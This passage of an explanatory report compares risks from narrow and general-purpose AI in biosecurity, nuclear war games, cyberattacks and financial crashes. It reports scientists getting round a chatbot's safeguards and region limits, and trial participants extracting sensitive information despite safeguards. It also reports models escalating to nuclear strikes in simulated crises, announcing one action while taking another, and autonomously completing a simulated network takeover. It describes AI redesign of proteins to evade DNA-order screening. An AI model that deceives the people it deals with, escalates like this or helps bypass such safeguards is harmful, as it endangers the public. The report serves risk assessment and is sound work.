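The trial surprised people partly because language models had done so well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 in total. Hindustan Times gives average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with language models and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own.

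The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). They gave 57 novices eight sets of written and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices had no science or engineering background and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had a technical background, could program, and mostly did one task each, either with the models or without them.

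Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four test sets that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The estimate of 1.42 is closer to what an attacker has to do than the estimate of 4.16, because it measures work with living cells rather than written answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, because the novices asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. Better interfaces could remove this bottleneck.

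The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading model. A stronger plan can still fail in practice, and a grader may reward a plan for being thorough even if one wrong detail would make it fail in the laboratory.

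Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial of every model, so they judge the danger from a mix of quicker tests. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic described it as the ability to functionally replace experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons.

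In June Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but decided that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same classification in July and, with some uncertainty, gave it to Mythos 5.1 in September.

These verdicts are compatible with the Active Site trial's result, because they concern models about a year newer and because a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without proof. Anthropic was also judging its own products. It has a commercial reason to avoid a finding that would restrict sales, although it gains from a reputation for caution.

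Anthropic ran two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. In the second, expert graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model's help and could credibly be carried out, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the results. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over practical ones, and it couldn't tell workable ideas from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

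If a later model crosses CB-2, Sandbrink's distinction will describe general-purpose AI less well, because a chatbot will then increase the maximum harm that skilled people can do. Users have already worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, in five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the users were working scientists and that the company couldn't "assert that they intended harm". Some had got round Anthropic's safeguards, including its restrictions on access from certain regions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

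The cases show that the people who use chatbots for worrying research aren't all novices. We can't tell from them how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. No published laboratory trial has measured how much a chatbot helps an expert, although experts need far less help than novices to become dangerous.

### What specialised models have designed

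Most evidence about design tools comes from demonstrations in which experts show that their own model can produce something. Readers have to judge how much the model contributed.

The first demonstration to draw wide attention involved toxic chemicals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company whose research Kasirzadeh cites, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new, but the team didn't make any of them.

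The figure of 40,000 can make the danger seem greater than it is. The toxicity predictions may be wrong, and some of the molecules may be impractical to make. An attacker who wanted a nerve agent could also find known ones in the scientific literature, so 40,000 more candidates would not remove his main difficulty. Poisons also don't spread from person to person, so one could cross the lower line in an attack on a crowded place but couldn't cause a pandemic.

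In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that they had used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 of them infected a common gut bacterium, reproduced and killed it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

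Bacteriophages don't infect people, and the developers of the Evo models had excluded viruses of humans, other animals and plants from the training data. The researchers started from a well-understood virus and relied heavily on expert judgement to choose which designs to make. Even so, only about 5% of the designs they tested worked. That is an excellent result for science, but an attacker with the same success rate would need the skill and supplies to make and test dozens of candidates.

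Design tools could also help an expert get past the screening of DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences no longer resembled those in the databases. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, most commercial screening programs failed to detect the redesigned versions, which all kept their function.

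The claim about function goes further than the evidence. Wittmann and colleagues only predicted by computer which proteins would still work, because making them would have been dangerous. After software companies updated their screening programs, these caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. Svetlana Ikonomova and colleagues tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that the design tools couldn't reliably preserve a protein's activity while also escaping detection. The original weakness was real but smaller than the Commission's account suggests.

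Many more tools exist than anyone has tested in this way. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most aren't dangerous, so RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience built a Global Risk Index to find the ones that might be.

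Of the 57 leading tools examined for the index in 2025, 13 fell in its highest category of concern. Eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. Zakaria (2026) described the tools as "a different threat surface" from language models in a January presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. RAND has since begun a follow-up, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

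The index scores what a tool could do if misused, how mature it is and how easy it is to obtain. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it finally assessed. Secrecy is sensible here, but it prevents outsiders from checking the scores. A high score also doesn't show that anyone has gained from the tool, because the index has no comparison group.

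The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took a more reassuring view of the tools in March 2025. They concluded that AI could help design relatively simple things such as individual proteins, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data was scarce. The tools also had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, according to a figure in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

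Six months later, the bacteriophages made this assessment partly out of date by showing that AI could write a working viral genome when it started from an existing one. They were much less relevant to predicting disease. A virus that kills bacteria in a dish has to do far less than one that spreads through a human population with immune systems, vaccines and hospitals. Researchers can also measure success in the dish within hours, but they cannot ethically test a designed virus on people.

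The National Academies also noted "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools. This gap remains the main obstacle to comparing the two kinds of AI. A randomised trial has compared what people achieved with and without chatbots. Experts have produced impressive results with design tools, but no one has measured what they would have achieved by other means in the same time.

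A fair comparison would need a harmless laboratory task and four groups, given either a chatbot, a design tool, both or neither. Researchers would have to run it separately for novices and trained biologists. Without such a trial, the demonstrations make it plausible that specialised tools are more dangerous in expert hands, but can't establish it.

### When an agent runs the tools

A trial with separate groups for chatbots and specialised biology models would also have to account for attackers who use both. Design tools are often awkward to use, because someone has to install them, prepare data, run several in the right order and interpret the output. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents built on language models can increasingly do some of this work on their own, which gives more people access to the tools. An expert can also use an agent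 with these tools to work through far more designs than before, which raises the worst harm he could do.

The danger depends heavily on which tool the agent uses. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that materially help with design, engineering or experiment planning, and on agents that create new tools. It sets aside many tools for classification, interpretation and quality control. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Active Site trial.

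If someone used an agent and a design tool to produce a pathogen, investigators should decide which kind of AI to blame by applying the test for decisive cause to each system separately. The answer depends on who the user is. The percentages in this table are invented and give each person's chance of success.

| User | Neither | Design tool alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
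| Expert | 1% | 20% | 2% | 25% |

The novice can't operate the design tool, so it doesn't help him without the agent. If we again assume that AI never turns a success into a failure, then when he succeeds with both, there is only a 1% chance that he would have succeeded without the agent and a 20% chance without the tool. The agent is therefore a decisive cause in 99% of his successes and the tool in 80%. For the expert, the agent is decisive in 20% of successes and the tool in 92%. The shares add up to more than 100% because both systems can be necessary for the same success.

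Investigators should therefore usually attribute a novice's attack to both kinds of AI, and an expert's mainly to narrow AI. If they can't establish how skilled the attacker was, they should name both systems without estimating how much each contributed. They should also check whether other design tools would have worked equally well. If so, removing the one the attacker used would have changed nothing, but removing all design tools might still have prevented the attack. Since the question is about kinds of AI, investigators should consider what would have happened without any design tools.

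Harm is harder to attribute to either narrow or general AI when an agent writes its own design tool. The tool is narrow, but it wouldn't exist without a general-purpose model. If the tool is decisive in an attack, so is the agent, even when the attacker is an expert, unless another tool could have replaced it. As agents get better at building software, more attacks that seem to involve only narrow AI may depend on general-purpose AI at an earlier stage.

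### What both kinds leave to people

The Congressional Research Service points out that someone still has to physically make an AI-generated design and test whether it works. The attacker faces the physical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan list, whichever kind of AI supplied the design.

Even trained people have failed at this stage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, a laboratory and a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, but he couldn't make one of its biological projects work, even with relevant written protocols. Sandbrink thinks a good AI assistant might have helped him by adapting instructions and diagnosing failures, but expects AI to help less with manual skills, such as handling a pipette.

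Robots could eventually replace some of that manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the instruments. A person using AutoDNA needs less skill, but only because skilled people have already done much of the work. People had to build the laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, and help when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals.

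Some scientists think the manual barrier is weak even without robots. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial gives this some support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder, and five completed the whole core sequence.

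But the trial left out several things a real attacker would have to manage. Active Site supplied the materials and laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one continuous project. They also had no need to hide their work, whereas an attacker has to buy supplies and practise for weeks without alarming suppliers, colleagues or the police.

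Governments can make it harder for attackers to order the DNA they need. The US imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to a *Science* headline and summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Screening orders should work better against a novice who follows a chatbot's advice and orders a known sequence than against an expert whose design tool has produced an unfamiliar one. Stricter screening could therefore reduce the risk from general-purpose AI more than the risk from narrow AI, unless the novice also has an agent that can run the design tool.

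## Simulated nuclear crises and simulated network attacks

Active Site could test part of a biological attack safely by having novices work with a harmless virus. Nobody can run a comparable trial of a nuclear crisis, or of an attack that shuts down a working hospital, so researchers use simulations. They have language models play the leaders of rival countries or attack a computer network built for the purpose.

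A simulation can show how a model behaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation will arise. The yearly rate of wars caused by a model's advice is roughly

$$g_{\text{advice}} = c \times u \times a \times f$$

where *c* is the number of serious crises per year, *u* is the share in which leaders consult a model, *a* is the chance that the model recommends an escalation that human advisers would not have recommended, and *f* is the chance that leaders follow the recommendation and a war results. War games provide evidence about *a*, though only if people play the same game for comparison. The other three quantities depend mostly on governments. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Bad advice is therefore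 a more plausible danger than a model that launches missiles itself.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict. Each simulation had eight nations, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times in each scenario, for 150 simulations in all.

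To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of

$$2^x - 4, \qquad x = 1, \ldots, 6$$

A conciliatory action therefore scores −2, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. They added up each nation's scores for the turn and averaged the totals across the eight nations. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score fell significantly in any scenario, but most of the increases weren't statistically significant. Two acts of non-violent escalation add up to 24, so a score of 26 doesn't necessarily mean war.

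GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 launched about one nuclear strike per simulation, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm launched about 20. This version once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played a game in 48 teams, advising an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, roughly matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

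Between the game's two moves, an American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Among the teams that had first tried to calm the situation, 65% of the human teams then turned aggressive, compared with 73% of the teams simulated by GPT-4 and 86% of those simulated by GPT-4o. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated teams made up entirely of strict pacifists and those made up entirely of aggressive sociopaths.

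Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one action and take another.

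At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule meant to imitate accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that this rule changed players' actions 46 times across the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals for each model include these accidents. Payne does identify the two that led to all-out war, but some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too.

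In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time. A government that tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its caution.

### Why the results differ so much

Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, along with seven other models, and got very different results. They collected about 380,000 answers to separate multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. On the questions about crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

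Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of individual choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, about half of Payne's 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the game itself, in which players face a hostile opponent, remember earlier moves and risk losing.

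The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real military doctrines, but the inconsistency is harder to justify because an official who asked only once might get a recommendation that the model would not repeat.

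Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions or play the same games as the models, so their results can't show that a model would give more dangerous advice than the officials it might replace. The comparison with experts does suggest a difference, but the models it tested are at least two years old.

### Playing to win

Critics object that the models may simply be playing to win. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, calls it a "category error" to treat games between models as war games, because war games are meant to study how people think, not to find the best strategy.

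Payne's rules do reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action usually gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. Rules and wording also affected the results in other studies. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, 28 of 36 matches (78%) ended in a nuclear victory. All 18 matches under earlier rules, which made a conventional attack harder, had ended that way. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Launching was always the winning move in that game, so a recommendation to launch is as much evidence that a model understood the rules as it is evidence of aggression.

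Researchers have offered three replies. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but they still escalated. Lamparth and colleagues emphasised to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, which didn't change the results. Payne points out that models behaved very differently under identical conditions, so the Cold War setting can't have dictated their choices.

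These replies help only a little. A model could easily guess that nations named after colours were invented, and Lamparth's models knew, with or without the reminder, that they were simulating a war game. Payne's reply shows that models differ, but not that they would behave in a real crisis as they did in the simulation.

A stronger reply is that military staff also prepare for crises with hypothetical questions and invented opponents. If a model treats a planning exercise as a contest to win, its recommendation could still end up in the options that planners give a president. So although the objection is a good reason to distrust the 95% figure, it does less to justify trusting a model as an adviser.

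### The false alarm of 1983

Computers could bring a country close to nuclear war long before language models existed, by reporting an attack that wasn't happening. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret command centre near Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a computer system there that analysed satellite data for signs of American missile launches. Around midnight, the early-warning system, Oko, sounded an alarm for one incoming missile (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83*, 2022). It went on to report five.

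According to bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*, a satellite had mistaken sunlight for missile launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide. He judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He didn't report it as an attack, which The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes as a breach of protocol.

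Oko wasn't AI in the modern sense, because engineers wrote its rules and it didn't learn from data. A war in 1983 would not have counted as harm from narrow AI. But a modern warning system could use a trained image classifier for the same job, and that would be narrow AI. In the United States, a training program that reached live warning screens caused a similar scare in 1979, and a faulty chip caused another in 1980.

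A false alarm gives leaders bad data, while the models in the war games gave bad advice, so preventing a disaster may require different safeguards in each case. A president who wrongly believes that missiles are on the way may reason carefully and still order a retaliation that kills millions. The best protection is a separate source of information, such as ground radar, but there may be only minutes to check it. Bad advice may be harder to recognise because it can be based on accurate information, so no sensor reading will prove it wrong. But other advisers usually have hours or days to argue against it.

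The cause of a war would also be easier to identify if the war began with a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had retaliated in 1983, the warning system would clearly have been a decisive cause, since no American missiles were in the air. Investigators would have a harder time with a president who followed a chatbot's advice to strike, because they would have to ask whether the generals in the room were also recommending a strike.

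Bad data is more likely to come from a narrow system and bad advice from a general-purpose model, but there are exceptions. A language model that summarised reports from several sensors could invent a launch or omit doubts about whether one had happened. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research showing that early American attempts to replace human players in war games with computer models led to more nuclear use. Those programs had no general abilities, so a tendency to escalate isn't unique to language models.

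Narrow automation has a longer record of real danger than language models, because it has produced false alarms in real warning systems, while language models have started nuclear wars only in simulations. There has been no nuclear war in the more than four decades since the 1983 false alarm. That is some reassurance, but mainly about systems in which someone like Petrov has the time and authority to doubt the computer.

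### Attacks on practice networks

Simulated cyberattacks are more realistic than simulated wars because the model has to break into working computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a practice network called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company's systems. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. A second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

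AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

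| Model | Corporate network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos had a 45% chance of completing the corporate network, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed the industrial network, which no model had done before. Developers have released stronger models since May, including GPT-6 Astra, so the table probably understates what models could do by late 2026.

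The results show that general-purpose models can be reliable over a long chain of steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96% at each step to complete all 32 in 30% of attempts, and just over 98% to complete them in 60%. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of attempts.

AISI also estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months is much faster than the yearly doubling in the earlier race between narrow and general systems, although harm doesn't necessarily grow at the same pace as ability.

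### From a practice network to a hospital or power grid

Both practice networks were small and had known kinds of weakness, and the models started with access to them. The networks had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that many organisations use, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

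Detection alone could make a large difference. Suppose a hospital's security staff have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps. The attacker would escape notice only 19% of the time, so a model that completed 60% of undefended attempts would succeed in about 12%. But an attacker who targeted ten similar hospitals, with a 12% chance at each, would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. Many hospitals also have old equipment and few security staff, so some may resemble the practice networks.

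Taking over a network also does not necessarily kill anyone. Hospital staff can return to paper records and send ambulances elsewhere, although delays may still kill patients. Power companies can operate some equipment by hand. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by closing switches at substations by hand. An attack would cross the lower line only if it lasted long enough, or spread widely enough, to overcome such measures.

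AI agents have already entered the networks of real infrastructure operators, as in the Swiss cases, but without causing major disruption. These intrusions support AISI's view that success in a simulation can carry over to real networks. They are also consistent with the view that breaking into a network is easier than causing a disaster.

### Narrow programs as attackers

The best-known narrow counterpart is probably Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest between automated hacking systems run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mayhem found flaws in programs, exploited them and repaired its own copies without human help. It later competed against human teams at a hacking conference and finished last. It worked in a simplified computing environment designed for the contest and didn't have to find its way through a company's network. Researchers have since trained narrow systems to move through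 simulated networks, but these are often highly abstract. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, for example, contains no real software to attack.

Mayhem's record isn't comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which had to combine many skills in one attack. A narrow system can be excellent at finding software flaws but still need a person to decide where to look, interpret an unfamiliar machine and recover from a failed attempt. So if an AI carries out the first large cyberattack mostly by itself, that AI will probably be general-purpose. Narrow AI could still contribute, for instance by cloning the voice of an employee whose password the attacker needs.

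A large cyberattack doesn't require AI of either kind, as NotPetya showed. If a general-purpose agent wrote and released a similar virus without human direction, the agent would be a decisive cause of the damage. If criminals used the agent to write a virus they could have written themselves, it might only have saved them a few weeks.

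## Economic crisis: past market failures, stress tests and official warnings

Central banks also run simulations, called stress tests. They assume a severe event, such as a collapse in share prices, and calculate how much banks would lose and how far the economy would shrink. The results show how much damage the event would do, but not how likely it is or whether AI would cause it.

AI could help cause an economic crisis in three ways. Trading programs could start a wave of selling that people are too slow to stop. Investors could lose the money they have put into AI companies, much of it borrowed. Or employers could replace workers so quickly that households cut their spending and other businesses fail. The trading programs would probably be narrow, while the systems replacing workers would mostly be general-purpose. Investors' losses are harder to classify because they could happen without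 any AI system doing anything wrong.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the fall within half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, spent nearly five months reconstructing the event, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is the fullest account.

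Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy these contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) noted that sellers were struggling to find buyers.

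At 2:32 an investment firm started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the sale to a program with one simple rule. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If $V_{t-1}$ is the number of contracts that changed hands in the previous minute, the number it tried to sell in the next was

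$$q_t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

The rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it wasn't. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began trading the contracts back and forth among themselves. If that raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would sell 2,700 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

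The firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months, using staff and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. By 2:45 standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level, and the futures had lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the fall to ordinary shares.

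The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically so staff could check for errors. With almost no genuine offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

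The selling program was not AI on most definitions. Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, it applied a rule that people had chosen, and it neither learned from data nor predicted anything. Some of the high-frequency traders may have used machine learning, but the regulators focused on how the programs traded, not how they were built. The selling program was also not the only suspected cause. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been active that day, pleaded guilty in 2016 to charges that included placing large E-mini orders he intended to cancel, a tactic that pushes prices down.

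### Knight Capital's lost 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* traces the error to the firm's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

Knight's staff had to update the router on eight servers and missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and on the server they missed, the setting still switched that function on. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier somebody had moved the code that counted the shares traded, so the router kept sending orders. While handling 212 small orders from customers, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.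 When it stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. According to the SEC, nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made all eight faulty. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

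The router wasn't AI either. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* describes a known coding defect that left the program unable to recognise when it had filled an order. A learning system can fail in the same way if its operators install it badly, so the case still shows the risk of giving fast software access to a lot of money. Knight lost about $10 million a minute and would have crossed the lower threshold of $1 billion in about 100 minutes at that rate, although its trading partners would probably have cut it off before then.

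Neither the Flash Crash nor Knight's trading loss became a crisis, because the losses didn't spread to firms that couldn't bear them. Knight's shareholders took most of the loss, investors put in $400 million within days, and another trading firm took over the company the next year. In the Flash Crash, prices recovered before most lenders could demand their money back from borrowers whose shares had fallen. The 2008 crisis was different because many of the mortgages behind it were never going to be repaid in full, and the banks that held them had borrowed heavily from one another.

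### Falling prices and lost output

By common estimates, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value at the bottom of the Flash Crash, ten times the upper line. General-purpose AI has since been involved in large falls too. On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable language model. Nvidia's shares recovered to above their earlier price within months.

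The same problem arises with the market fall of late 2026. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) shows the S&P 500 at 7,573 on 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections. By 26 November, Financial News reported it at 7,183, about 5% lower. The companies in the index are worth roughly $60 trillion, so shareholders had lost about $3 trillion on paper. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called the correction limited but saw it as a reason for caution, according to Nova's *ЕЦБ предупреди, че изкуственият интелект увеличава опасността от мащабни кибератаки* (2026).

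If every fall in prices counted as damage, almost any bad month would cross the upper line, whether or not AI had anything to do with it. A fall in prices also isn't all loss to society, since anyone who buys at the bottom gains what the seller gives up. A better measure is lost output, the goods and services that an economy would have produced without the crisis but didn't. If $Y_{0,t}$ is output in year *t* without the crisis and $Y_t$ is actual output, the damage over *T* years is

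$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(Y_{0,t} - Y_t\right)$$

By this measure, the Flash Crash, DeepSeek's release and November's fall did little or no damage. A financial harm can still be enormous, because even 0.1% of annual American output is around $30 billion.

### Many firms with the same model

Knight's failure involved one faulty program at one firm. *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey, warns about many firms relying on similar models. Gensler and Bailey expected firms to buy data from the same few suppliers, hire people with similar training and build on the same few designs. In such a monoculture, a false signal could make many firms sell at once, even if each had tested its own model carefully.

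A small calculation shows how much variety among models matters. Suppose 20 large funds are divided equally among the available models, with each fund depending on one. Each model gives a false sell signal on one trading day in 100, independently of the others.

| Different models in use | How often more than half the funds wrongly sell on the same day |
|---|---|
| 1 | Once every 100 trading days |
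| 2 | Once every 40 years |
| 5 | Once every 400 years |
| 20 | In effect, never |

The improvement from one model to two depends on their mistakes being independent. If both models were trained on the same data and half of one's mistakes coincide with the other's, more than half the funds will sell together once every 200 trading days, or more than once a year. Regulators who judge the danger by counting the models on the market could therefore badly underestimate it.

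Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann add that AI could make panics faster. When markets fall, a fund can hold on or sell, and the better choice depends on what other funds do. Suppose it loses $1 billion if everybody holds on, $2 billion if it sells early, and $10 billion if it holds on while the others sell. It should sell once it thinks the chance of the others selling is above about 11%. People may need days to reach that point, but AI programs monitoring one another could get there in minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets when a shock is mild, because the programs would quickly calculate that holding on is better. AI could therefore make small disturbances rarer but serious ones worse.

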